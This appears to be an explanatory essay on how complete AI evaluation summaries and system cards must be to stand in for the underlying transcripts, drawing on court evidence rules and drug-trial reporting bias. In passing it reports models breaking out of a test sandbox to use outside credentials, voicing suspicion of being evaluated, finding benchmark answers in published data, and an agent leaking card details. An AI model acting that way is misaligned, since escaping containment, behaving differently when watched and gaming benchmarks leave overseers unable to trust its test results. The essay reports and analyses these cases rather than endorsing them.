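# How complete must summaries of AI evaluations be for readers to rely on them without the underlying data?

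## What an evaluation summary condenses, and who relies on it

An AI evaluation tests an artificial intelligence model by giving it a set of tasks, then recording and scoring what it produces. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and independent groups run their own, to learn things like how well it writes software or how much it would help a person who wanted to make a weapon. The underlying record consists of the tasks, prompts, settings, full text of everything the model did, grades, logs and evaluators' notes. Hardly anyone outside the developer opens that record. Most people read a shorter summary of what it shows, and use that to decide what to buy, regulate or insure, or how worried to be. How reasonable that is depends first on what the summary leaves out.

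### From a task to a published number

In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Each percentage condenses a very large number of model actions. The steps from actions to summary are easier to follow in an evaluation whose record anyone can download. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) for agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools such as a web browser. They published all the logs. One of the benchmarks, AssistantBench, gives agents multi-step research tasks on the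 web.

An evaluation summary can reduce the task set and the model version to a benchmark name and a model name. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that the leaderboard uses only part of AssistantBench, and readers can't tell from a score labeled with the benchmark's name which tasks the testers left out. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that resellers may serve a compressed version under the same name as the full one. The name in a results table may therefore not identify the exact model tested.

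The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and limits during the test. (Many researchers call the part that wraps the model a scaffold.) On AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions required agents to return a blank if they could not find the answer, while the harness's instructions required them to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some models responded by explaining why they were abstaining, which counted as an answer and lowered their scores in a way readers could not detect from the accuracy figure.

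Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. It does not always work as they expect. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. AssistantBench's instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even when it had already found the information for them. The final score reflects only the settings the testers chose, so readers can't tell from it which other settings they tried and abandoned.

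The testers then start the runs, each of which is one attempt by a model at one task. Many runs go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model. On three of the benchmarks, agents met a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Someone has to decide whether such a run counts as a failure, and readers seldom learn what they decided. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported, alongside the headline score, how many runs failed, crashed or went missing. In 31 of the 51 entries they scored, the software dropped such failures without showing a count, and in 11 it included them in the result without flagging them.

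Each run produces a transcript, the full text of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns the transcript into a score, and for a leaderboard it may need only the final answer. The rest of the transcript can reveal problems that the score doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search their transcripts and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench they found eight cases in which an agent had found the correct answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper, and others in which agents did well by guessing from common patterns. They also point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while reaching a wrong answer.

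The choice of grader and counting rules can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Masters and colleagues rescored stored outputs, changing only the procedure that turns outputs into a score. Results moved by up to 20.9 percentage points, and on one customer-service benchmark the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed.

Once the graded results are averaged, a reader can no longer see which tasks the model failed. A prose summary then condenses the averages further. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the company's internal cybersecurity tests in a single sentence, stating that the model meets or exceeds two earlier models on all the cyber evaluations that the card reports. The sentence gives no percentages, and its wording leaves open whether Anthropic ran other tests that it did not report.

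### How big the record is

Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs for about $40,000. Their logs hold 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or about 115,000 tokens per run. At three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page, one run is about 170 pages. That is probably much too high an estimate of the reading, because an agent usually resends its whole history to the model at each step, and the count then includes the repeats.

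The record for one model on one benchmark is smaller, but still more than anyone will read before a meeting. The 1,634 transcripts that the team searched for shortcuts and errors came from 36 pairings of model and harness, or about 45 transcripts each. Forty-five average runs contain about 5 million tokens, or nearly 8,000 pages by the same generous estimate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that the whole collection had grown to 29,923 runs by 54 models by October 2026. Even the owners of such a record read only a sample of it or search it with software.

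### Four kinds of summary

A model card is a developer's document describing one model's uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), with worked examples for a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the intended length as a page or two. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long, and the safety evidence is in a separate 217-page report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes reading through that report and finding it frustrating. Despite its length, he often had no way to tell what the scores meant.

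A system card is a longer document that describes a released model or product, including its safety evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, is 232 pages long, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Companies use the label inconsistently. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) records that Meta has used it for short explanations of how Instagram and Facebook rank posts, while Microsoft publishes comparable material as Transparency Notes. One card can cover many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users, among others.

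In a risk report, the developer argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose, using test results as evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers February to July in 186 pages, by the count in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report deals with models acting on their own, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

An audit summary is a short published account of an outside reviewer's assessment. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed one section of that August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a one-sentence verdict that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That verdict is several steps removed from any transcript,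 since it draws on a risk report, which draws on evaluation results, which come from the runs.

### Who reads them, and to decide what

A company that wants to buy an AI product may get all its evidence from the supplier. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a review team that receives a thick package of documents and still cannot tell whether the test results apply to the configuration it would be buying. The team must decide whether to approve the product for use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that it must also decide at which points a person should check the output. People who download free models make the same kind of choice more quickly. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), studied some 32,000 model cards and found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads.

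Regulators use a summary to decide which models to look into and what to ask the developer. An insurer covering a firm's use of an agent has a harder task, because the premium depends on the size of losses as well as their frequency. An accuracy score gives at best the frequency, because abstaining from a task and leaking a card number lower the score by the same amount.

Researchers decide whether a gap between two models is real enough to base further work on or whether they must pay to run the test again. The public, including voters and potential investors in Anthropic's planned share sale, decides whom to believe. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) observes that most of what the public knows about the risks has come from the AI companies.

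A fact is material if leaving it out could change a reasonable reader's conclusion or decision, so which facts these readers need depends on what they are deciding. A researcher comparing two models needs to know how many tokens each was allowed to use, but a voter probably doesn't.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether they can rely on a summary may be asking whether it reports the record accurately, whether the record is good evidence, or whether the conclusion follows from the record. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

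System cards can contain errors. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it. The card had said that the model had a limit of a million tokens in one test, when its budget was unlimited. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a larger correction. That card had reported scores from the public version of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, instead of the semi-private one. It had also said that the model trained only on the public training puzzles, when it had trained on the public test puzzles too. Readers who had only the cards had little chance of catching these mistakes.

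A summary can mislead even if it contains no false statements. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less sure, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. That doubt looks material because Anthropic refers to the same doubling when it assesses research capability in the Opus 5.5 card.

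A summary can match the underlying data even when those data are poor evidence. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that a harness from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included actual test questions among its worked examples. They discarded those results, which could have matched the logs exactly and still been worthless as a measure of skill. A second case is less clear-cut. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for its predecessor. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% figure may therefore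 be correct for the test but a poor guide to how often the model would do the same in real use.

A summary also condenses the step from evidence to conclusion. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from the automation of research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reader could accept every number in a report like that and still reject the conclusions drawn from them.

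A complete summary settles the question of accuracy because it contains every material fact and is traceable, meaning that someone with access to the record can find the part that supports each statement. Readers without access still depend on someone else having done so. Completeness cannot fix a leaky test or a bad argument, but it helps readers find these faults. If the summary names the harness and its version, a reader who later hears of a leak knows which scores to disregard. If it states what result was defined in advance as crossing a threshold, the reader can check the verdict against the numbers.

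How complete a summary must be depends on whether it is a substitute, meant to replace the record, or a reading aid, meant to help people through a record they can also open. American federal courts apply Rule of Evidence 1006 to substitutes and Rule 107 to aids. Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard is a reading aid, since anyone who doubts a score can download the runs behind it. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card is a reading aid to the card. For readers who cannot see Anthropic's logs, the card itself is a substitute, and they have no way to recover anything material it omits.

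## What courts require before a summary can replace the record

Courts often let jurors rely on a summary of documents they will never read. How much judges demand of the summary depends largely on whether the opposing party can see the documents. If it can, judges leave most of the checking to that party, which has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. If the documents are secret, someone else, usually the judge, has to compare the summary with them.

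### When the other side can inspect the documents

In an American federal court, a party that wants to prove a document's contents must normally produce the document. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Sinha, 2026) calls Rule of Evidence 1006 a narrow exception. The rule lets a judge admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the contents of documents that are voluminous, admissible and too hard to examine conveniently in court, provided the other parties can examine or copy the documents. The current wording took effect on December 1, 2024 (Conrad, 2024, *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure*).

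The volume requirement is easy to meet. In *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. James A. Bray, Defendant-appellant* (1998), a jury had convicted Bray, a postal clerk, of embezzling about $20,000. The evidence included charts in which a postal inspector had condensed four clerks' daily sales forms, more than 1,200 by the court's estimate. Circuit Judge Ryan wrote for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that documents need only be numerous enough to make them difficult and inconvenient to take in, not literally impossible to read. The transcripts of one model on one benchmark, at about 5 million tokens, would easily meet that standard.

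The underlying documents must be admissible, so a party cannot use a summary to bring in material that a judge would otherwise exclude. The judge must exclude a summary of documents that are irrelevant, unfairly prejudicial, of unproven origin, or hearsay that no exception covers. An equivalent rule for AI evaluation would forbid developers from reporting scores from a faulty test, even accurately. Kapoor and colleagues applied that standard to their own work when they discarded their contaminated TAU-bench results.

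The party offering the summary must make the originals or duplicates available at a reasonable time and place, and the judge may order that party to bring them to court. According to a standard treatise that Ryan quotes, the opponent needs the documents to prepare questions for the summary's author or to make its own charts in reply. The committee that drafted the 2024 amendment left it to trial judges to decide what access is reasonable, but told them to make sure that every party has a fair opportunity to evaluate the summary. Neither the opponent nor the judge has to compare the summary with the documents, so if the opponent does not, it is quite possible that nobody will.

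Rule 107, which took effect on the same day, covers illustrative aids such as drawings, flip charts and computer simulations, which parties use to help jurors follow evidence or argument presented in another form. Its conditions are looser, and a judge may allow an aid unless the danger of misleading or confusing the jury, causing unfair prejudice or wasting time substantially outweighs its usefulness. But an aid is not evidence, and jurors may not take it into the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. According to the committee note reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023), the drafters set this limit because jurors who study an aid without a witness or lawyer to put it in context may misread its purpose or give too much weight to the witness who used it.

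Courts had been confusing the two kinds of summary, and the committee lists the resulting mistakes in its note to *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Some judges told jurors that a Rule 1006 summary was "not evidence", even though the jurors might never see the documents themselves. Some would not admit a summary until the documents were in evidence, which defeats its purpose. Others refused a summary because some of the documents were already in evidence. Under the amended rule, a judge may admit the summary as evidence whether or not the documents are in evidence, and may not tell jurors to treat it as anything less than evidence.

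Bray's trial judge made the first of these mistakes. He told the jurors that the charts were "not in themselves really substantial evidence" and that the real evidence was the underlying data. The prosecutor objected that this instruction left the jurors with nothing to rely on, because he had chosen not to put the forms in evidence. The judge came to agree and refused to repeat the instruction at the end of the trial. The appeals court also found that the original instruction was an error, though one that helped Bray.

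Early decisions under the new rules distinguish fairly clearly between summaries that count as evidence and charts that only illustrate it. *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) describes an Alaska case about children in state custody, Mary B. v. Kovol. The judge admitted charts of how many placements the children had over six years, because the data were admissible and too voluminous to examine in court. In Gardens v. United States, the Court of Federal Claims let a plaintiff use charts and tables as illustrations but would not rely on them as evidence.

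### Accurate, neutral and open to questions

Judges also require a summary that replaces the record to be accurate and free of argument. Rule 1006 does not state either requirement. Judges enforce both through their general power under Rule 403 to exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury more than it helps.

On accuracy, Ryan wrote that "Nothing should be lost in the translation." He seems to have meant that a summary must not omit anything that would change what a juror concludes from the documents, which is close to the definition of a material fact. No summary could meet that standard literally, and the court accepted charts in Bray's case that replaced daily figures with quarterly and monthly totals.

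He was stricter about additions. A summary that replaces the documents must not include its author's conclusions in labels, captions, highlighting or anything else. Jurors take the summary into the jury room, and each look at a slanted one is in effect a short closing argument for one side. The danger is greater when they have no documents to compare it with.

The person responsible for a summary must usually answer questions about it. In Ryan, the court expected testimony from the witness who supervised the summary's preparation. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, requires that the opposing party be able to cross-examine the preparer with all the documents used to make the charts. State courts have similar rules. In an opinion published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), the judges let a non-expert witness present a summary because he had personally examined all the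 evidence it covered. By that standard, someone who had read only other people's notes on the documents would probably not qualify.

The charts in Bray's case met these tests. Two showed that Bray and his partner's stamp sales stayed level over two years while their stamp orders kept rising. The other two showed that sales and orders ran level for the clerks who replaced them. The prosecution argued that Bray and his partner had needed more and more stamps to make their books balance at audit time. Bray's lawyer objected that the second pair of charts covered only four months and so missed holidays and changes in postage rates. He also called it argumentative to compare accused clerks with clerks who had not been accused. Ryan answered that the charts clearly showed the different periods, so the jury could decide how much weight to give the comparison. Bray also never claimed that the charts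 misstated the forms, which counted against him. He complained that the prosecution had handed over the forms late, but his lawyer had turned down the trial judge's offer to reopen the evidence so that he could challenge the charts.

The comparison was therefore acceptable partly because the charts showed its main weakness. The same reasoning applies to a table that compares two AI models tested under different conditions. A reader will know to discount the lead of a model that had a larger token budget only if the table includes the budgets.

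Courts have rejected other summaries for their wording. In United States v. Hawkins, an Eighth Circuit case from 2015, the exhibit repeatedly used argumentative terms to restate what witnesses had said. According to Sauer and colleagues, the court found it inadmissible for that reason alone. A practitioners' article from the Federal Bar Association (2010) recommends neutral headings and cites United States v. Babajian, in which the judge ordered the adjectives "true" and "inflated" removed from a summary. In the Colorado Judicial Branch opinion, the judges held that a trial court abuses its discretion if it admits charts that characterize the evidence. The Eighth Circuit is more permissive and allows charts to include assumptions and conclusions if they are based on evidence in the record.

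A recent case shows how hard it is to keep interpretation out of a summary. In *United States v. David Johnson*, Circuit Judge Clay (2026) upheld Johnson's conviction for four armed robberies in Ohio. An FBI agent had turned thousands of pages of phone and Google location data into maps on slides. Sauer and colleagues, who represent the prosecution, give the history. At a first trial, the judge kept the slides out of evidence. The jurors asked for them during deliberations, did not get them, and could not agree on a verdict. At the second trial, the judge admitted the slides along with the underlying data, and the jury convicted Johnson on every count. Two trials are not enough to tell how much the slides mattered.

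The slides added details that were not in the phone records, including labels for the robberies, the place where someone had used a stolen credit card, and an arrow showing the order of events. The appeals court still approved them, as a type of summary that Ryan had described in Bray's case. Such a summary goes to the jury along with the documents, with a warning that it is only as reliable as they are. Johnson's lawyer, van Stempvoort, objects in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that this lets in argumentative exhibits that Rule 1006 forbids. Both trials took place before the 2024 amendments, and it is unclear how far the new rules allow this intermediate type. In July 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case, arguing in part that the amendments had made the question less important.

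Another federal rule, Rule 106, deals with omissions. If one party introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury also hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it. The committee note that Capra and colleagues reprint gives the example of a murder suspect who admits that he owned the weapon but adds that he had sold it months earlier. A prosecutor who quotes only the admission has misled the jury, so the defense may supply the rest. The right covers only material that corrects a false impression, so a suspect who first denied the crime and later confessed cannot demand that the jury hear the denial too. This suggests a workable test of whether an evaluation summary is complete enough. The writer may leave out relevant material unless the omission would make the rest of the summary misleading.

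### The Arkansas abstract

Under Rule 1006, a summary replaces some of the evidence in a trial. For more than a century, Arkansas used one to replace the record of the whole trial. From 1885, anyone who appealed to the state's supreme court had to write an "abstract", a condensed version of what had happened in the lower court, and the justices decided the appeal from it. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Acceptance of Records on Appeal in Electronic Format* (2019) repeats Justice George Rose Smith's 1977 explanation that seven justices could not all read the single typewritten record, and in practice would not. Much of the record, such as captions, signatures and irrelevant testimony, was also useless to them.

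The rules called for an "impartial condensation, without comment or emphasis", as quoted in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *City of Dardanelle v. City of Russellville* (2007). According to the Arkansas Supreme Court, a later version required the summary to include material testimony, meaning testimony the court needed to confirm that it had jurisdiction, understand the case or decide the issues. The losing side's lawyer had to write this impartial summary while seeking to have the result overturned.

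The court kept this lawyer in check mainly by penalizing omissions. If the abstract left out the evidence on some point, the justices assumed that the missing evidence supported the ruling under appeal. If the abstract was "flagrantly deficient", the appeal normally failed, whatever its merits. *The End of an Era* (Burchfield, 2019) tells the history of the rule. In one case from 1975, the argument depended on a contract clause that the lawyers had left out of the abstract. The contract was in the record, but the justices declined to look there. They said they could not tell whether the precedents applied without knowing what the contract contained, and they affirmed the ruling.

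These defeats were common. In 1999 alone, the state's two appeals courts disposed of 22 cases without reaching the merits and left at least one issue undecided in another 19 because of deficient abstracts. A judge of the lower appeals court counted 94 reported cases on flagrantly deficient abstracts between 1970 and 1998. He said the true number must be much higher, since the courts did not usually publish such decisions.

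The justices could spot a missing contract clause because the argument referred to it, but they were much less likely to spot a distortion. Burchfield repeats an example from two members of the court's committee on civil practice, in which an abstract misrepresented a witness by joining testimony from the top of one page to testimony from the bottom of the next. The other side's lawyer, having been at the trial, could object, but a justice who read only the abstract would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

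Because courts penalized omissions, lawyers also had a reason to include everything. One appeal with a single issue came with a 25-page argument and two bound volumes totaling 400 pages. But courts could also punish excessive abstracting as a violation of the same rule, so lawyers found it hard to know how much to include.

In 1989 the court let lawyers file an appendix with copies of the crucial pages of the record instead of condensing the record in an abstract. Lawyers included too many pages, often left out the required table of contents, and wrote statements of facts that were too thin to guide anyone through the rest. The justices found these cases slower and harder to decide than cases with abstracts, and they brought the abstract back in 1991. The justices, who had to read the abstracts, valued them much more than the lawyers who had to write them. In 2001 the court kept the requirement,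 although 94.3% of the lawyers surveyed at a bar association meeting wanted it gone. The justices did agree that they should see documents as photocopies rather than in a lawyer's paraphrase, and they began to give lawyers a chance to fix a deficient abstract before losing the appeal.

Lawyers could still lose after that second chance. In one family case, the Arkansas Court of Appeals (2014) affirmed the ruling because counsel had made only minimal changes when told to redo the brief.

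Electronic records removed the original problem. In 2019 the justices concluded that each of them could now open the record on a tablet or laptop, and they proposed abolishing the abstract. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Final Rules for Acceptance of Records on Appeal* (2020) made the change final. An appellant now writes a longer statement of the case and the facts, citing the page of the electronic record that supports each point. The old duty remained where no electronic record existed. In one such case, Chief Judge Harrison (2021) sent back a nursing home's brief because of problems with its abstract.

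In the 2019 order, the justices still called condensation "absolutely essential". They replaced a summary that substituted for the record, and that its readers could not check, with one that served as a reading aid. The new summary had a page reference for each important statement, and any judge could open the record.

### When the record stays secret

Sometimes one side can't give the other the documents because they would reveal an intelligence source or a military secret. Courts have three well-known ways of handling this, and in each, someone independent of the summary's author has the power to see the originals.

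The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 covers American criminal cases in which classified information may come out at trial. Congress passed it partly because defendants who had worked for the government could threaten to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges. The judge first decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether the information is relevant and admissible. If it is, prosecutors can ask under section 6(c) to replace it with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge must agree if the replacement gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the information would.

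The test is what the defendant can do with the summary. A summary may omit names, dates and methods and still pass if the defense would not have used them, but it may fail because of one missing detail on which the defense depends. The judge decides by comparing the summary with the original. The defense can often help, because in many of these cases the defendant already knows the secret and wants to use it. The judge has less help under section 4 of the same act, which deals with the exchange of evidence before trial. Prosecutors can ask in private for permission to hand over a summary, and the defense may see neither the original nor the request. The judge then has to work out what a defense lawyer would have found useful, so some judges let defense lawyers explain their theory of the case in private.

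If the judge finds the summary inadequate, the government must either disclose the classified information or give up the prosecution. In United States v. Fernandez, prosecutors had charged a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica with making false statements about the supply of arms to Nicaraguan rebels. He wanted to use classified details of the agency's facilities and programs in the region to show that his statements had been true. The trial judge found that the proposed replacements were not detailed enough to let him do so. The attorney general would not release the details, so the judge dismissed the charges. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1990.

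The second method, the Vaughn index, comes from disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, giving only general reasons. In Vaughn v. Rosen (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington held that these were not enough. Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen, and the trial judge would have had to search a large volume of documents without his help. The court told the government to list each document, or part of one, that it was withholding, with the specific exemption and justification for each.

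A Vaughn index describes what an agency has withheld and gives the reason for each omission. Even an index that reveals very little of the documents' contents can give a requester grounds for a challenge. For example, if it lists a four-page memo by date and subject, withheld under the exemption for internal deliberations, the requester can argue that the memo records a final decision and so isn't exempt. The judge may check the index by privately reading the documents or a sample of them, but often relies on the index and an official's sworn statement instead. The agency still has to prove that the exemption applies. If its index is vague, the judge can order a better one, inspect the documents or order their release. Some AI laws now require developers to give a much shorter account of what they have redacted.

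The British rule arose from control orders, which allowed the government to impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial. The evidence was often secret, seen only by the judge, the government's side and a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who represented the suspect's interests. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate could not normally discuss the case with the suspect. If the evidence concerned a particular journey, for example, the advocate could not normally ask the suspect why he had made it, and the suspect might not offer an innocent explanation because he didn't know the journey was in question.

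In Home Secretary v AF (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed a recent judgment of the European Court of Human Rights and held that the suspect must receive the gist of the case. The gist must include enough detail about the allegations for the suspect to give the advocate effective instructions. The government may withhold its sources and much of its evidence. But if it discloses only general assertions, and the case rests decisively on the secret material, the hearing is unfair, however convincing the judge finds that material. The judge decides whether the gist is sufficient after reading the secret evidence and hearing the advocate. Two years later, in Tariq v Home Office, the Supreme Court did not require the same disclosure in an employment claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. How much a person must be told therefore depends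 partly on what they stand to lose.

### How far the comparison holds for a system card

Someone who reads a system card cannot demand the transcripts, as an opponent could under Rule 1006, and no judge has read them and ruled that the card is a fair replacement. The nearest equivalent to a judge is an outside reviewer who has seen some of the record, but the developer usually chooses the reviewer and decides how much to show. The card's author also does not have to answer questions about it.

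A court may accept a summary without checking it against the record. Nothing in Ryan's opinion suggests that he or his colleagues compared the postal charts with the forms. They relied on Bray's side having had the chance to do so and reporting no errors. This is reasonable when the opponent has a lawyer and may go to prison if the charts are wrong, but less so when the record is open to everyone and nobody in particular has a reason to read it. The public logs behind Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard make its scores more trustworthy than scores without logs, but readers who want to rely on this should find out whether anyone outside the team has gone through the runs in question.

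Courts also know what question a summary must help answer. A judge can ask whether a defendant has substantially the same ability to make a defense because the judge knows the charges and usually the defense. A developer writing a system card has no such question to test it against. A hospital buying a model and an insurer pricing a policy need different facts, so a card might serve one well and the other badly. The developer could get closer to the courtroom test by stating which decisions the card is meant to support. Readers making other decisions would then at least know that the card wasn't written for that purpose.

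The ban on argument fits some AI documents better than others. A risk report is an argument by design, so no judge who followed Ryan would admit one in place of the data. Risk reports can still be useful. Courts hear arguments from lawyers and opinions from experts, but jurors know who is arguing, and under Rule 702 an expert's opinion may not go beyond what the expert's methods can support. A document that both summarizes the data and argues from it becomes a problem when it is the only account of the data that readers will get. The Opus 5.5 system card, for example, draws a conclusion in its one-sentence verdict on cyber tests. That is harmless if the scores are a few pages away, but an executive summary often circulates without the pages behind it. Rule 107 keeps illustrative aids out of the jury room because of much the same danger.

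The largest difference is probably in who bears the consequences of an omission. In the procedures above, it is generally the party that wrote the summary or wanted the secrecy. A judge excludes the chart, the appeal fails, prosecutors lose their case or the agency has to release the document. A developer that leaves an unflattering result out of a system card may face no consequences, because readers don't learn that the result exists. Readers can impose a small penalty by borrowing the old Arkansas presumption. If a card omits something the developer surely knows, such as how many runs failed or what the model scored on a test reported for its predecessor, they can assume the answer would not have helped the developer's case.

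That presumption will sometimes be unfair. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details of dangerous tests, and sometimes they forget things. Arkansas also found that harsh penalties for omission produce very long documents. An entry like those in a Vaughn index would deal with most of these problems with little extra work. The developer would state that a particular result is missing and why, so that readers could weigh the reason.

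Some readers can get closer to the position of a party in court. A company negotiating a large contract can ask to inspect a sample of transcripts or question the people who ran the tests, and can refuse to buy if turned down. A regulator may be able to compel both. Members of the public can do neither, but they can still check the summary itself for the qualities that judges look for, such as neutral labels, stated test conditions and references that readers can follow to a source. A document can have all of these and still be wrong. For example, the Opus 4.8 system card gave a mistaken token limit in specific, neutral language.

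## What medicine and accounting require of shorter reports

Judges rarely learn how much a summary has left out, because they depend on the other side to point out omissions. Medical researchers have measured such omissions by comparing published reports of drug trials with the longer documents behind them. The published reports left out a lot, and the omissions usually made the drug look better. Accountants instead wrote rules for auditors who vouch for shortened accounts.

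### From a patient's form to an abstract

A drug trial is reported at several levels of detail. Doctors fill in case report forms for each patient, noting test results, symptoms and side effects at every visit. The company uses these forms to compile a clinical study report, which sets out the methods and results and lists data for individual patients in its appendices. Regulators use study reports when they decide whether to approve a drug. A journal article condenses the trial to perhaps ten pages, and its abstract, which is often all that busy doctors read, condenses it again to a few hundred words.

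*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reexamined these layers for a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 teenagers. The forms came to about 77,000 pages, or 280 per patient, compared with a generous estimate of 170 pages for an average AI agent's run. Study reports are shorter but still long. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) found that in a sample of 78, the median report had about 450 pages of text and main tables and another 550 pages of listings.

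A writer may not even work from the next most detailed document. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a ghostwriter at a medical communications company drafted the journal article on Study 329 from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. A reader of only the abstract was therefore four steps away from the patients' forms.

### Missing trials and missing outcomes

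Researchers need a complete list of trials to find out what journals omit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes close to having one, because it receives trial plans in advance and requires companies seeking approval for a new drug to report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

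The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. Only three were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, appeared successful, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

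The gap also distorted estimates of how well the drugs worked. Researchers measure this with an effect size, the average difference in improvement between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% too high. For individual drugs the excess ranged from 11% to 69%. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or editors had turned them down.

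Much of this bias would have remained even if every article had reported its own trial accurately, because readers can't tell from a summary of one trial that another is missing. The problem also extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of earlier work, found examples in 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments.

Wieseler and colleagues also measured how much is left out of public reports of individual trials. They work at Germany's main agency for assessing drugs and treatments, which had obtained full study reports for 101 trials while preparing 16 assessments. They listed 1,080 outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, strokes, symptoms and side effects. For each outcome, they checked whether a document gave enough figures for another researcher to include the result in a pooled analysis. A phrase like "no differences" did not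 count. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes. Journal articles and results posted in public registries together did so for 39%, and articles alone for 23%.

Some of that gap comes from 15 trials that had no public report. For the other 86 trials, the study reports were complete on 87% of outcomes and the public sources on 45%. For outcomes concerning deaths, the study reports were complete on 100% and the public sources on 64%. For the side effects of most concern for each condition, such as suicidal behavior in people taking antidepressants, the study reports were complete on 84% of outcomes and the public sources on 30%.

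These percentages do not show how often readers came to a wrong conclusion. Wieseler and colleagues counted missing outcomes, but they checked only one antidepressant to see how often the missing figures would have changed the verdict on a trial, so some of the omissions may not have been material. The sample is also unusual, because companies supplied the reports voluntarily and the agency did not get a full report for 62% of the trials it wanted to use.

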